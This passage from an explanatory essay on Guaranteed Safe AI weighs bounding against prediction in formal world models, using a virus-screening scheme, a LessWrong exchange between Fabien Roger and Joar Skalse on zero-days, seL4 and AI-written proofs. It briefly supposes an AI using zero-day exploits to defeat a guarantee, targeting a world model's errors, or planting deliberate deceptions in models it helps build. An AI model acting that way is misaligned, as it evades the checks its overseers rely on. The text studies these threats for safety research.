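### Tightness brings prediction back

A more serious problem is that a useful envelope often has to vary by case, as with the reservoir's narrower range for the dry season, and varying it requires prediction.

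*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that bounding the danger from a virus requires much less than the whole-body simulation that critics said would be needed to predict whether it is dangerous. The model checks each protein that the virus encodes against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether the two could interact in a way that lets the virus enter. If no pair could, the virus can't infect a human. The model doesn't have to predict how ill anyone would become.

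This removes a lot of detail, but it still relies on accurate predictions about pairs of proteins, and an error there could let a dangerous virus through. The rule is also too cautious, because it would block some helpful gene therapies, which need to enter cells to work. The post therefore proposes that researchers also build a collection of antibodies that neutralise the proteins flagged as potential threats. Laboratories would then refuse to make a sequence only if no antibody exists for it. That would make the envelope much more useful, but someone would have to validate that each antibody works. The post says the whole scheme is beyond current capabilities.

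### Would a cautious model let any code run?

People on LessWrong argued about the same problem in software after the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues appeared. Fabien Roger asked what a formal world model would need for the modest guarantee that a screen correctly shows which Python program a computer is running. An AI could break this guarantee with a *zero-day*, an undisclosed software flaw. Roger asked whether the model would have to include every zero-day, or all the hardware and software would have to be formally verified. The alternative was a conservative model that outputs "maybe a zero-day" whenever the AI does something unfamiliar.

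Another participant argued that this alternative gains little. If the model can't distinguish zero-days from safe code, it has to treat all code as suspect, and then no code can ever run. Distinguishing them would probably take nearly as much intelligence as the AI itself has. On this view, nearly all the work is in making a model that predicts well, and letting the model be cautious hardly reduces that work.

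For example, suppose one in 1,000 programs that an AI submits has a dangerous flaw, and the specification allows one flawed program to run for every million submitted. A model that can't tell flawed programs from safe ones has to reject them all. To approve any, it needs a test that misses at most one in 1,000 of the flawed programs. Caution makes this easier only because the test is allowed to reject some safe programs too.

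Joar Skalse, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, replied that the world model needs to predict only the variables that matter to the specification, and only for outputs that the AI might produce. The critic doubted that this makes the task easier, because almost anything in the world can influence those variables. As a comparison, the critic said that a model that only had to predict scientific papers in lower case would still need nearly everything that a full text predictor needs.

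Skalse answered with examples of proofs that people already produce. Cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable under stated assumptions without predicting the people who use it. Programmers can prove that a program will finish within a fixed amount of time and memory without predicting its inputs. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate. Skalse thinks that some specifications for AI could be equally narrow, such as never copying itself to an external computer.

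The critic accepted that such checks improve safety but asked what a new world model would add, since conventional tools can already verify software and bridges. The critic thought a model would have to be very capable to extend what people can check, and that one as capable as GPT-3, an early language model, would not be enough even if humans could read it perfectly. Skalse replied that safety proofs usually need narrow but deep abilities, while GPT-3's are wide but shallow. For example, people might use a detailed model of the human body to prove that a chemical is safe to swallow, even if the model contained nothing else that a drug-designing AI has learned.

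The critic also asked how an AI could act if its actions had to be safe under a million different models. Skalse replied that models can disagree about details and still agree on what matters. You can't guess the floor plan of a random building, but you can be nearly certain that it has a door and a roof.

Elsewhere, Skalse gives an example that combines prediction with bounding. Suppose developers want to prove that a chess-playing AI can't lose within a certain number of moves. They could train a network to model the rules of chess, estimate how often it is wrong, and prove the claim relative to that model. Learning the rules is much easier than learning to play well. The model has to predict the effect of each move exactly, but the proof covers anything the opponent might do, including strategies that human testers might not think of. Skalse concedes that the AI might target the model's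 remaining errors.

The zero-day objection is strongest when a verifier has to judge arbitrary code. It is weaker if the AI has to write its code in a form the verifier can check and submit a proof with it. The verifier then doesn't need a list of flaws, because it rejects any program without a valid proof. Developers have written such a proof for seL4, a *microkernel* (the small core of an operating system), though it took a great deal of human labour. The proof still depends on the hardware behaving as its model describes. And proving that a program meets its specification doesn't help if nobody can specify what the program must not do.

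### What AI-written proofs and models change

Such proofs have become easier to produce since that exchange. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reported that AI success rates on miniF2F, a set of mathematical problems for automated provers, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems have since far exceeded that rate, and in 2026 they write computer-checked proofs of research mathematics.

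When proofs are easy to produce, several remedies for excessive caution become more practical. A verifier can split an envelope into many more pieces or check a controller that reacts to new observations. Developers can also require proofs for ordinary software that was never worth verifying by hand. This weakens the zero-day objection, at least for newly written code.

But proving theorems faster can't show whether the river can deliver 26. The post quotes a critic who agrees that AI will help with theorem proving but argues that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification.

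AI can help with the models too. The post proposes an assistant that suggests parts of a model and looks for consequences that would surprise the model's human authors. For the reservoir, it might point out that the model has no variable for seepage through the dam. Such suggestions are especially useful for envelopes because an engineer can widen the model to include a possible leak without knowing how likely it is, while a forecaster has to give it a probability. If the suggestion is wrong, the envelope is looser than necessary but still valid.

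The post advises against fully automating the modelling, because the AI's mistakes or deliberate deceptions would then enter the model, and says humans should be able to audit the result. An AI assistant may also have the same blind spots as the AI that the model is supposed to constrain. More capable planners will find more of the remaining gaps in the model.

### Where each argument holds

Bounds are easier to validate than accurate predictions when the limit comes from how something is built. An auditor can check the size of a gate, the load a bridge can carry or the memory available to a program without forecasting the weather or what users will do. Bounds are also easier to validate when the specification leaves plenty of room, so that a rough upper limit is enough.

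When failures are rare and testers can observe many independent trials, models that bound what can happen take about as much effort to validate as models that predict it. A test record with no failures supports a bound of 1% and a forecast of nearly zero equally well.

Prediction is hard to avoid when harmful and useful actions differ only in details that a simple model leaves out, as with gene therapies and viruses, or safe code and code with a hidden flaw. The post doesn't recommend guaranteed-safe methods for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. It also describes them as less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do and for systems dominated by chaotic dynamics. It describes them as more promising for electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood.

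At the reservoir, the limit on the upstream dam's releases is easier to validate than a forecast of the dam operator's decisions. But a bound on the river's inflow is harder to validate than a forecast of it, because a hydrologist can check a one-day forecast the next day, while an inflow that occurs on one day in a million comes about once in 2,700 years.
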